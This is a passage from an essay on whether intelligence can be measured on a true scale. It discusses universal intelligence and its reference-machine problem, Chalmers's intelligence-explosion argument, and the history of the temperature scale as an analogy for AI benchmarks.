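where π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

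This measure includes all tasks, which answers the objection that any choice of tasks is arbitrary, but the score then depends mostly on how the tasks are weighted. As *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance on the simpler ones determines almost the whole score. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low. *Universal Intelligence* leaves open whether humans would score much higher than some learning programs.

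The weights also depend on the reference machine, which here is an abstract computer. Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 1 and 2 bits, so their weights are ½ and ¼. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, and agent B earns 0.5 and 0.6. A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.40. On a machine that swaps the two complexities, A scores 0.325 and B scores 0.425.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any computable way of behaving, some choice of weights gives it nearly the maximum score. The choice of weights can also bring AIXI, the ideal agent that the measure ranks highest, close to the minimum. The construction puts most of the weight on an environment that gives no further reward once an agent departs from the favoured behaviour. So until someone fixes the machine, the measure doesn't even put agents in order.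 Requiring a machine that is simple to describe only moves the choice elsewhere, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, because simplicity also depends on the machine used for the description.

C-test ONE also depends on its reference machine, but the three machines Hernández-Orallo used give almost identical rankings of the twelve models, with rank correlations from 0.92 to 0.99. Leike and Hutter's result concerns weights that nobody would choose in practice. *Universal Intelligence* predicts that the choice among reasonable machines will make little difference for highly intelligent agents. This may be right, but nobody can compute Υ exactly to check.

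Once someone fixes the reference machine, no agent can score above AIXI. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a response to Chalmers, Hutter considered whether such bounds leave room for an explosion, and separated growth in speed from growth in intelligence. A ceiling on Υ rules out unlimited growth in it and limits the gaps between agents' scores. If a mouse scored 0.3, the best human 0.7 and AIXI 0.9, then Chalmers's AI++, a machine as far above that human as the human is above the mouse, would be impossible because it would need to score 1.1.

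That conclusion holds only for differences in Υ. Suppose the ceiling is 1 and successive machines score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The gains in Υ shrink from 0.09 to 0.009, but each machine falls short of the ceiling by a tenth as much as the one before, so on a logarithmic scale of the shortfall they advance by equal steps. Order alone establishes that AIXI is at the top, but not whether a machine ranked just below it is close to it.

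### An explosion without a measure of intelligence

Chalmers has a version of his argument that avoids measuring intelligence altogether. It uses two particular capacities, G and H. G might be programming ability, and H some other ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. Chalmers writes G′(x) for the highest level of G that system x could give to a system it creates. He then assumes that we can create systems with more G than we have, and that among the systems descended from us, whenever G(a) > G(b),

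G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

If we can build a machine with 1.1 times our own G, that machine can build one with at least 1.1 times its G, and so on without limit. If every level of H has some level of G that guarantees it, H will grow without limit too.

This removes both the need for a single attribute that all minds share and the comparison with a mouse. Chalmers calls it an open question how far the capacities correlate, and finds a link with scientific ability more plausible than one with happiness.

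But the condition on G still compares ratios. Chalmers requires only that the numbers for G put systems in the right order, adding that one might ask for more. If only order matters, we can replace every G with 2 − 1/G. Values of 1, 1.1 and 1.21 then become 1, 1.09 and 1.17, and later values stay below 2, so the condition fails even though the machines are the same.

Natural units do help here. If G is the number of working programs that a system writes in a day, anyone can check whether each generation improves on the last by 10%, and whether returns diminish. If a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the machines level off about 21% above where they started. But the conclusion is then only about programs per day. How much H a given amount of G brings is a separate question, and H would need its own units before anyone could say how far a machine exceeds us in it.

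### How temperature became a quantity

Temperature was once in a similar position. The philosopher Hasok Chang's history of it, *Inventing Temperature* (2004), begins with people's sense of hot and cold and with thermoscopes, early seventeenth-century instruments that showed which of two things was hotter but had no reliable scale. Investigators then looked for fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water, and divided the interval between them into degrees.

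When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer with the same fixed points reads about 44, and a water thermometer about 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly, one would already need to know the temperature. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to get around this problem by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts, so that he could calculate the mixture's temperature. Mercury thermometers came closest to the calculated values. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, which others had good reason to doubt.

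In the 1840s, Victor Regnault tested, without relying on theory, whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed much better, so he preferred them. His test could rule out a type of thermometer, but it couldn't prove that air expands evenly, since instruments can all be wrong in the same way.

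William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, supplied the theory. A perfect heat engine takes in heat Q₁ at a higher temperature and gives off heat Q₂ at a lower one, and he defined the temperatures so that

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂.

This doesn't depend on any particular substance. An engine that takes in 1,366 joules at the boiling point of water gives off 1,000 at the freezing point, so the first temperature is 1.366 times the second. Physicists could now calculate how far real gases depart from the ideal and correct their thermometers.

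Some of these steps have counterparts in measuring intelligence. Because abilities are correlated, minds can be roughly ordered within a species or among current AI models, though not across all minds. Fixed points are easy to find because an AI model stays the same unless someone retrains it, and the Epoch index uses such models as anchors. De Luc's step has no counterpart, because nobody can mix two minds to make a third that is known to be halfway between them.

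Hernández-Orallo's three reference machines are a first attempt at Regnault's step. But two of them belong to the same family and all three learned from human text, so they are rather like thermometers that use the same liquid. Checking whether different kinds of instrument agree is a harder test. For the ten models with both scores, ability on C-test ONE correlates at 0.87 with the Epoch index, but individual models lie up to 26 bits from the line that relates the two, which is about a third of the distance between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

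Kelvin based his temperature scale on laws about heat and work that held for steam, air and every other substance. Nobody has found a law of this kind that holds for chimpanzees, people and language models alike. Levin's theory comes closest, because it gives bits of difficulty a meaning that doesn't depend on who takes the test, but it describes only the work that one search method may need to solve a problem.
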